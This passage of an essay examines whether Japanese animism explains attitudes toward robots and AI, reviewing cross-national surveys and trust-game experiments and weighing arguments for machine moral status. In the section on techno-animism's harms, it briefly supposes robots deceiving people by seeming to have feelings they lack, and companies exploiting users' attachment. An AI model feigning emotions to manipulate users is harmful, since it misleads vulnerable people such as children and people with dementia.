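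Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, surveyed 1,979 people in Japan and 1,802 in the United States. Participants saw pictures of three humanoid robots and rated 13 short scenes from completely acceptable to completely unacceptable. In these scenes, for example, somebody keeps firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods, mocks a robot's drawing, or leaves a robot out in the rain. Japanese participants found the mistreatment less acceptable than American participants did, by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized difference.

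The survey did not include the same scenes with human victims, so it cannot rule out that Japanese participants are stricter about bad behavior in general. Someone can also object to smashing a robot because it is expensive. Ikari's team found that Americans reported more empathy than the Japanese, and that more empathetic people in both countries were more protective of robots. Differences in empathy therefore cannot explain why the Japanese scored higher.

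The second study, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), used real money. In many experiments, most of them in Western countries, people cooperate less with AI partners than with human ones. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) uses a recent name for this pattern, the "machine penalty". Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with their earlier data from 604 people in the United States.

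Each participant played a single round of one of two games, against either a person or an AI. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player can then give both of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Since the first player has already cooperated, the second player faces no risk, and their choice shows whether they are willing to exploit the other side.

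In the United States, 75 percent of second players cooperated with a human and 34 percent with an AI. In Japan, the figures were 66 and 56 percent. The other game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time and each does better by defecting. Americans cooperated with humans 49 percent of the time and with AIs 36 percent of the time. In Japan, the rates were 41 and 42 percent.

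Karpus and colleagues also asked the players how they felt afterwards. Among those who had exploited a cooperative AI, guilt on a scale from 0 to 6 averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5, still less than the Japanese players who had exploited an AI.

The paper's abstract says that this kind of exploitation is "absent in Japan", which is too strong. Japanese second players cooperated somewhat less with the AI than with humans, and the researchers calculated that the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size. It is safer to conclude that Japanese participants exploited the AI less than Americans did, though the evidence for this comes mainly from the Trust game. The difference between the countries was not statistically significant in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone. The Japanese data also date from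 the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT, and the AI had no body or face, only a line of text on a screen.

These two studies should change the picture from the earlier surveys. Kureha was right in 2021 that the evidence for a special Japanese affinity for robots was poor, but it is better now, at least for moral concern and fair dealing in comparisons with the United States. This doesn't mean that Japanese people like robots more, because a person can think it wrong to kick a robot without wanting one at home.

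### What would show that animism is the cause

If Japanese people do treat robots better than Americans do, researchers who want to show that animism is the reason would first have to measure animist belief, rather than assume that all Japanese people hold it. They would then have to find that, within Japan, people with stronger animist beliefs treat robots better. They would also have to find that Japanese people hold these beliefs more strongly than Americans on average, and that the difference in how they treat robots shrinks when the comparison is between Japanese and Americans with equally strong beliefs.

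An explanation that meets all these conditions could still be wrong, because fondness for a robot might lead someone to animism, as it did for the priest Ōi. But an explanation that fails them is doubtful.

Most of the studies do not measure animist belief. Karpus and colleagues mention Japanese animism as background but did not ask their players about it. They did ask about religiosity, which made no systematic difference to how people treated the AI. They offer other possible reasons for the Japanese players' guilt, such as a stronger concern for reputation or a habit of imagining a human who would gain or lose from the AI's result.

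Karpus and colleagues also suggest that Japanese people may credit robots with feelings more often. They cite *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021), which they say found people in Japan more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain. Attributing feelings to robots needn't be animism, since someone can think that an advanced robot has feelings and that a kettle has none.

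Koga and colleagues measured animist belief by asking 1,818 people in Japan and 137 in Sweden which items on a list have life. The list included a cat, the sea, the wind, "your car", "your phone" and AI. They then examined how this belief and other attitudes were related to negative feelings about AI within each country, and found that the two countries looked more alike than different. They chose not to compare the countries' overall attitudes because they had recruited people through acquaintances, mailing lists and a paid survey site. The study therefore cannot show whether animism accounts for any difference in attitudes between the countries.

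*Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2022) reports two studies that measured animism in people from several cultures. Animist belief influenced people's general tendency to see things as having minds or spirits, which in turn influenced how much thought, emotion and intention they attributed to robots. This is good evidence that animism affects attribution, but the studies were not about affinity. On affinity, Ikari and colleagues cite Okanda and colleagues (2019), who found that Japanese adults with more animistic tendencies were more inclined to see robots as possible friends and to hold moral beliefs about them. This meets the condition about differences within Japan, but it cannot explain a difference between Japan and another country, because the study covered only Japan.

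Of these studies, only the survey by Ikari and colleagues can be used to check all the conditions. Its animism scale includes questions close to ideas in the Record of Tool Specters, such as whether people feel pity for a long-used thing when they throw it away, and whether they think old tools hold part of their previous owners' souls.

Within Japan, people who scored one standard deviation higher on animism showed, on average, 0.19 standard deviations more moral concern for robots, after the researchers controlled for empathy, age, gender and other factors. In the United States the relationship was slightly negative, at −0.07. But average animism scores were practically the same in both countries, and Americans were as likely as Japanese people to feel sorry for their old belongings. Higher animism in Japan therefore cannot explain the gap.

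The results from Ikari's team are the strongest evidence against the usual explanation, but they are open to objection. The team left out the part of the scale about divinity in nature because it was so closely tied to Shinto. This made the comparison fairer but removed the beliefs that Robertson and Ito consider most important, on which Japanese people might well have scored higher.

The other reply is that animism may work differently in the two countries even if people in both are equally animist. Animism goes with more concern for robots in Japan and slightly less in the United States, so the gap between the countries is wider among people who score high on animism than among those who score low. Something in Japan may turn a feeling for objects into concern for robots. If so, explaining the gap requires identifying that factor, and it isn't enough to say that the Japanese are animists.

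The link within Japan is also less impressive than it looks, because Ikari and colleagues combined the animism questions with a second questionnaire, which includes a question about how far the average robot has consciousness. People who say that robots are conscious will naturally object more to hurting them, whatever they believe about household objects. People also score higher on the combined scale if they believe that cows have intentions, which doesn't make them animists.

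Ikari and colleagues think the main cause of the national difference is anthropocentrism, the view that humans are superior to other beings and matter most. It predicted less concern for robots in both countries, though much more weakly in Japan, and Americans scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on it. Anthropocentrism therefore meets every condition that animism fails, but it can explain only a small part of the gap. If it reduced concern at the rate found among Americans, the difference in scores would account for roughly a seventh of the difference in concern between the countries.

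Familiarity with robots explains the gap between Japan and the United States less well. Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots*, list exposure, history and religion as possible reasons why Asians and Westerners react differently to robots. But in Ikari's data, Japanese and American participants reported the same amount of contact with robots and robot stories, and people with more contact were slightly less concerned about the mistreatment of robots. Most of the gap therefore remains unexplained.

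### Seeing something humanlike and hurting it anyway

Evidence from actual robots also suggests that people can see a robot as humanlike without feeling affinity for it. Nomura and colleagues (2016) asked children who had mistreated a robot why they did it. According to Kureha, the children saw the robot as humanlike rather than as a mere machine. They hurt it out of curiosity, for fun, or because somebody else told them to.

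The study was about children who had already misbehaved, so it provides little evidence about any who held back because the robot seemed alive. But seeing the robot as humanlike did not stop these children, and it may have been part of the attraction, since someone who is curious about how a victim will react has to think that it can react.

Adults in the Trust game did something similar. Among American second players, 83 percent expected the AI to cooperate, and when it did, most of them took the money.

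## Whether the tradition supports moral status for machines

Americans who exploited the AI in the Trust game felt little guilt, while Japanese players who did the same felt more. This difference does not show which group was right, because the players wronged the AI only if it has moral status.

Three arguments draw on Japanese tradition to conclude that some machines have moral status. The philosopher David Gunkel makes a version of the argument from cultural difference in *Robot Rights* (2018). The other two, from inherent nature and from service, are reconstructed from the Record of Tool Specters, whose author was promoting Shingon Buddhism and had no view on machines.

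### The argument from cultural difference

Gunkel is replying to a set of principles for robotics from a British research council. Under these principles, robots are simply tools, if very special ones, and humans are always responsible for what robots do. As Kureha reports the passage, Gunkel says that this seems right from a Western point of view but not from some others, and that it is ethnocentric to treat the Western view as universal. His example is Japan, where the city of Nanto gave a family register to Paro, a therapy robot shaped like a baby seal. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

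1. The principle that robots are just tools claims to hold for everyone.
2. People in Japan treat some robots as more than tools.
3. It is ethnocentric to impose one culture's idea of a mere tool on another culture.
4. Therefore, nobody should take it for granted that robots are just tools.

This modest conclusion does not imply that anyone can wrong Paro. That claim would require the further premise that a thing has moral status wherever people treat it as more than a tool.

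The studies in which Japanese participants treated machines better than Americans did give the second premise some support, but Paro is a poor example of it. Paro has a family register (koseki), the legal record of Japanese nationality and family relationships, which lists its date of birth as November 7, 2010, and its inventor, Shibata, as its father. According to The Japan Society's review of a book by Jennifer Robertson, Astro Boy and Doraemon have registers too. Both are cartoon characters, so officials can evidently issue a register without believing that its holder can be wronged. Šabanović (2014) also uses Paro as one of three cases in which Japanese roboticists appeal to culture to win acceptance for their work.

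Even a register with full legal force would not show that a robot matters for its own sake. States register cars, for example, without having any obligations to them. In *The Robot Koseki*, Jones (2019) proposes the koseki system as a model for regulating robots. Paro's entry is also compatible with the British principle, since it names a human behind the machine.

Robertson draws a harsher lesson from the case. In a talk described in University of Alaska Anchorage's *Research* (2016), Robertson compared Paro with a young Korean man who had married into a Japanese family and would appear only as an addendum to the family's register. Foreigners who have lived in Japan for decades cannot have their own register unless they naturalize. Robertson concludes that the Japanese system favors members of the Japanese nation, whether human or robot, while Western systems favor humans over robots. If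 this is right, Gunkel's example of a more inclusive ethics actually shows an exclusive one. The Korean husband obviously has moral status without a register of his own, so having a register is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral status.

Arisa Ema, a Japanese researcher on AI and society, raises a similar worry about a clause in the ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. The clause requires an AI to follow the same rules as the organization's members to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". In Carnegie Council's *Designing the Workplace with AI and Robots, with Arisa Ema*, she attributes the clause to researchers' desire to create humanlike AI and points out that many people still lack sufficient rights.

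The added premise is the weakest part of the argument. If custom decided who has moral status, a society that treated its slaves as tools would be making no mistake. Gunkel can reply that he only wants Westerners to be less sure of themselves, and that seems reasonable. But using Japan as a corrective is hard. *AI·佛性·倫理* ("AI, Buddha-Nature, Ethics"), by the Buddhism scholar Shigeki Moro (2020), gives an example. After the engineering association IEEE added Buddhism and Shinto to its guidelines on the ethical design of AI, the ethicist Kanzaki Nobutsugu objected that the sources for the non-Western traditions were mostly by Westerners writing in English. The Shinto part relied on Jensen and Blok's article on techno-animism, whose Shinto examples turned out to be partly Buddhist.

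### The argument from inherent nature

The epilogue of the Record of Tool Specters suggests an argument that does not depend on what anyone's customs are:

1. All things, animate or inanimate, share the same uncreated nature.
2. Whatever has this nature matters for its own sake.
3. A robot has this nature, because it is a thing.
4. Therefore, a robot matters for its own sake.

The narrator asserts only the first premise, and uses it to show that tools can become Buddhas. Without the added second premise, no conclusion follows about how to treat a tool.

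The roboticist Mori Masahiro, known for the "uncanny valley", the idea that robots unsettle people when they look almost human, comes close to supporting moral status for machines. He holds that robots have Buddha-nature, and he said in 2018 that objects have dignity just as humans do. His Zen teacher, Gotō Eizan, went further and said that robots are already enlightened and only humans go astray.

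Moro doubts that this makes robots moral patients, the philosophers' term for beings that others can wrong. Mori gives no reason to treat a robot differently from a stone. He recommends respect for robots as part of the training by which people correct their own view of the world, so the benefit is to the human. Also, if robots are already perfect and have no desires, it is hard to see how anything people do could be bad for them.

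The argument from a shared nature also applies to every kettle, and Moro remarks that if everything is a moral patient, the question is no longer about AI. In *Consider the Xenobot*, Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj follow the philosopher Benjamin Hale in separating the questions of which things deserve moral consideration, what about them we should consider, and how much weight to give it. The shared nature answers only the first question, so knowing that a robot and a dog both have it doesn't help someone decide which to save.

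Yuko Takahashi (2025), an ethicist, makes a stronger objection in *「人と人以外との倫理」をめぐって* ("On 'Ethics Between Humans and Nonhumans'"). Takahashi argues that if people, dogs, robots, dandelions and Mars are all the same kind of being, it does not follow that people must protect any of the others. Takahashi thinks such duties need a hierarchy like the Christian one, in which God makes humans the stewards of creation, though the same hierarchy can also encourage people to use other things as they please. The claim that these duties need a hierarchy seems too strong, since humans could have special responsibilities because they understand what they are doing, even if they have no higher rank. But Takahashi is right that equality among all things alone does not create duties.

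A defender of the scroll can reply that its tools not only share in a universal nature but also repent of their crimes, want enlightenment and train for it. A kettle that has never wanted anything would then have a weaker claim to moral status than the club that beat the rosary and later repented.

This reply gives a way to rank claims, but it changes the argument. The argument now depends on whether a thing can want, regret and try, which are the kinds of abilities most Western philosophers look for in a moral patient. Mori cannot use the reply, because he does not accept that nonliving things aspire to enlightenment. Moro also points out that if all things can aspire to enlightenment, they must all have selfish desires too, and may exploit others to satisfy them, as the tool specters did when they ate people.

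Buddhism also has a much narrower test for moral status. It traditionally distinguishes sentient beings from everything else, and holds that harming an animal is wrong for the same reason as harming a person. In earlier work, Moro started from Buddhist texts that equate being alive with having consciousness, and concluded that a computer might one day have a stream of consciousness and so count as a sentient being. A Buddhist can therefore take the moral status of AI seriously without making any claim about ordinary tools such as kettles. On this approach, a machine's moral status depends on whether it is conscious, which a secular philosopher would also want to know.

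The argument from inherent nature has one strength, which a thought experiment of Moro's illustrates. Suppose that all humans, animals and plants disappear and only AI survives. If machines matter for their own sake, they should still matter in that world. Moro thinks Mori's theory barely applies there, presumably because it is about how humans should train themselves. The scroll's doctrine would still apply, since the shared nature does not depend on anybody being there to respect it.

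### The argument from service

The tools in the story do not appeal to their inherent nature when they complain. They claim a reward for their faithful service, and they do so before New Year's Eve, when they receive souls. In Reider's translation, one of the specters later introduces a Chinese poem with a remark about "the old tools without souls we once were". If we take the complaint at face value, their owners were in debt to them while they were still ordinary objects:

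1. The tool served its household faithfully for many years.
2. Anyone who benefits from long and faithful service owes something to whoever or whatever provided it.
3. Therefore, the household owes the tool something.
4. If people owe something to a thing, it has moral status.

The second premise is plausible for human servants, who give up time and strength they could have used for themselves and can enjoy a reward. A kettle gives up nothing, and it is no worse off in an alley than in a cupboard. This is easy to miss because the tools in the story talk before they have souls, so readers sympathize with them as they would with any ill-treated speaker. The philosopher Vincent Müller makes the same objection about robots. *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023) summarizes him as arguing that we may wrong a robot's owner by mistreating the robot, but we can no more wrong the robot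 itself than we can wrong a pencil or a toaster.

Müller's view fits the common position that moral status requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. The main alternative is the relational approach of Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, which might seem to support moral status for the tools. Coeckelbergh points out that we never observe another person's mind directly. We respond to how people look and behave, and treat them decently without asking for proof that they are conscious. He concludes that ethics should start from how people actually deal with robots and how robots appear to them, not from what is inside the machine.

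The Japanese philosopher Ōmori Shōzō held a similar view, which he called animism. Jirō Inohara (2022), in *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論* ("Recent Debates on the Moral Status of Robots"), quotes him as writing in 1981 that trees, stones, humans and robots neither have nor lack minds in themselves, but come to have minds or not through how we live with them. Ōmori's animism is closer to Gygi's animation as practice than to the scroll's doctrine of a shared nature.

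Inohara objects that the relational approach offers no way to decide whose experience should count when practices conflict. For example, some people treat farm animals as fellow creatures and others treat them as raw material. Gunkel tries to avoid the problem by borrowing from Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another's face makes a demand on us before we know what the other is. Inohara thinks this has so far produced little beyond advice to remain open.

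The tools' complaint illustrates a difficulty for the view that a thing's moral status depends on how people relate to it. Their owners felt nothing for them and threw them out, so on this view the tools had the least status just when they were complaining. A relational philosopher can say that the owners *should* have felt more, but must then give a reason beyond the relationship they actually had. The argument from service at least bases the debt on what the tools did, which their owners cannot undo by ceasing to care.

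Some philosophers instead object to what mistreating a robot does to its owner. They argue that a person who kicks a robot dog becomes crueler, whether or not the dog feels anything. Robert Sparrow accepts that cruelty to a robot can reflect badly on someone but denies that kindness to one can reflect well on them. The memorial services for needles look like a counterexample, because a seamstress who thanks her needles may be showing real gratitude for her working life. Even then, her gratitude would make her admirable without giving the needles any moral claim on her.

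Recent writing on AI relies more on the relational approach than on the scroll. Tamura (2025) uses techno-animism to argue that we should ask what AI systems already do in human networks rather than what they lack, such as consciousness. This is a good reason to study those networks, but affecting people's lives is not enough for moral status, since a dam changes the lives of everyone around it and cannot be wronged. *A(I)nimism* (2025) presents an art installation in which people talk with everyday objects through a language model. The installation may change how people feel about an object, but it does not give the object any more of an inner life.

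*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a more direct case for a relational approach. It argues that the usual tests of moral status require access to inner states, which we have no way to infer in artificial systems. That claim is too sweeping, since we have excellent reasons to think that a kettle feels nothing. The uncertainty about advanced AI is real, but we can respond to it with caution without giving up on sentience as a criterion. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj report that Coeckelbergh himself lists uncertainty about a robot's standing as one reason to treat it with consideration, which only makes sense if something about the robot itself might matter.

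### A kettle, a robot dog and a new robot

The differences are easier to see when all the arguments are applied to the same three objects: a hundred-year-old kettle, a robot dog its owner has thrown away, and a robot switched on for the first time today.

| Basis of the claim | Old kettle | Discarded robot dog | New robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural difference | Only where people honor old kettles | Where people hold services for robot dogs | Only where people honor robots from the start |
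| Inherent nature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inherent nature and practice | No | No | Only if it can really want something |
| Service | Strongest | Some | None yet |
| Relationship | Only if somebody cherishes it | Weak once nobody cares about it | Depends on how people respond to it |
| Sentience | No | Almost certainly not | Depends on the machine |

Under the argument from service, a long-used kettle has the strongest claim to moral status, while a new robot has none because it hasn't served anyone yet. This makes the argument hard to apply to AI, since the newest machines are the most likely to have minds. If a new robot could suffer, it would be wrong to torture it even before it had done anything for anyone. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, whom Inohara cites, argue that we might owe such a machine more than we owe a human stranger, because we would have made it and chosen what it is like.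 We would have that obligation even if the machine never served anyone.

The robot dog is harder to judge because it has given its owner something like companionship. But most of the duties that come to mind are owed to the owner. When Sony stopped supporting its older AIBOs, it hurt people who had come to depend on them. Nyholm and colleagues mention a similar suggestion that a company may have a duty not to delete a chatbot its users love. It is also hard to say which dog would be owed something for its service, since A-FUN repairs AIBOs with parts from other AIBOs.

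Another proposal, from Magdalena Hoły-Łuczaj, is that artifacts have moral status because humans can affect their physical integrity and so their continued existence. She limits this to physical objects, so a kettle would have moral status but a chatbot would not, however intelligent it was. That seems backwards if we are worried that AI might have experiences.

Only two views in the table, sentience and the version of inherent nature that requires practice, give a new robot a moral claim because of what it can feel or want. The practice version comes from the scroll, but it supports moral status for a machine only if the machine has certain abilities, and we cannot use the scroll to detect them.

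### Whether animism would be good for us

A society might be better off if people treated robots as if they had souls, whether or not the robots do. Kureha calls this the evaluation in the theory of techno-animism.

Kureha complains that supporters of techno-animism rarely say what its benefits are. Okuno blames terrorism, war, environmental destruction and the excessive pursuit of efficiency on a gap between humans and machines, which techno-animism is supposed to close. Kureha replies that becoming fond of a weapon is unlikely to prevent a war. A more plausible benefit is less violence against robots. In 2015, somebody in Philadelphia tore the head and arms off hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot from Canada. The robot ethicist Kate Darling has suggested that seeing robots as more humanlike may discourage such attacks, but the children who mistreated a robot in Nomura's study already saw it as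 humanlike.

Kureha then lists possible harms of praising techno-animism, including that it could draw attention away from social problems in Japanese robotics. Robertson found that roboticists built conventional ideas about men and women into their robots, and that some dismissed questions about women's work as Western. Praise for a special Japanese attitude makes it easier to dismiss questions this way.

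The other harms could occur in any country:

- People might come to prefer robots to other people and become lonelier.
- Robots might deceive people by seeming to have feelings that they lack.
- Manufacturers might exploit people's attachment, for example by claiming that a robot has needs that are expensive to meet.

Kureha doubts that all of these problems are serious. There is not enough evidence that robots make people lonelier, and some studies report benefits for people with dementia and for autistic children. Kureha also thinks that most users are knowingly playing make-believe, although small children and people with dementia may not realize that it is a game. Kureha concludes that treating robots like animals is usually harmless and that we can deal with the problems case by case, though the problems are still a reason not to celebrate the tendency.

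Kureha does not qualify the worry about manufacturers in this way, and that worry seems the most serious of the three. Make-believe does not protect owners against it, because someone who knows that a robot dog feels nothing can still pay whatever the company asks to keep it running.

In an exchange that began in 2023, Kureha defended an ethics of robots based on evidence. Takahashi objected to this whole method in 2025, citing Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Takahashi believes that animism exists in Japan and comes from its traditions, but denies that this makes it a good basis for ethics. In Takahashi's view, supporters of techno-animism mistakenly treat the fact as an ideal, and Kureha is wrong to expect scientific evidence to show how humans and robots should live together.

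Takahashi is right that no survey could show that a robot has moral status or that loneliness is bad. But the claim that animism suits a society with robots is partly a prediction about the effects of adopting animism, and evidence can count against a prediction. If praising animism made it easier for companies to overcharge grieving owners, that would be a reason not to praise it, given the uncontroversial judgment that overcharging them is wrong. Kureha needs both the evidence and this moral judgment, which should have been stated more openly.

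Takahashi dismisses the harms Kureha lists as unimportant for this question, partly because Kureha had already played most of them down. But Takahashi has a similar worry about social problems. People who treat the way things are as the way they should be have no reason to change anything, and Takahashi suspects this habit may contribute to Japan's poor record on gender equality and its reluctance to accept immigrants.
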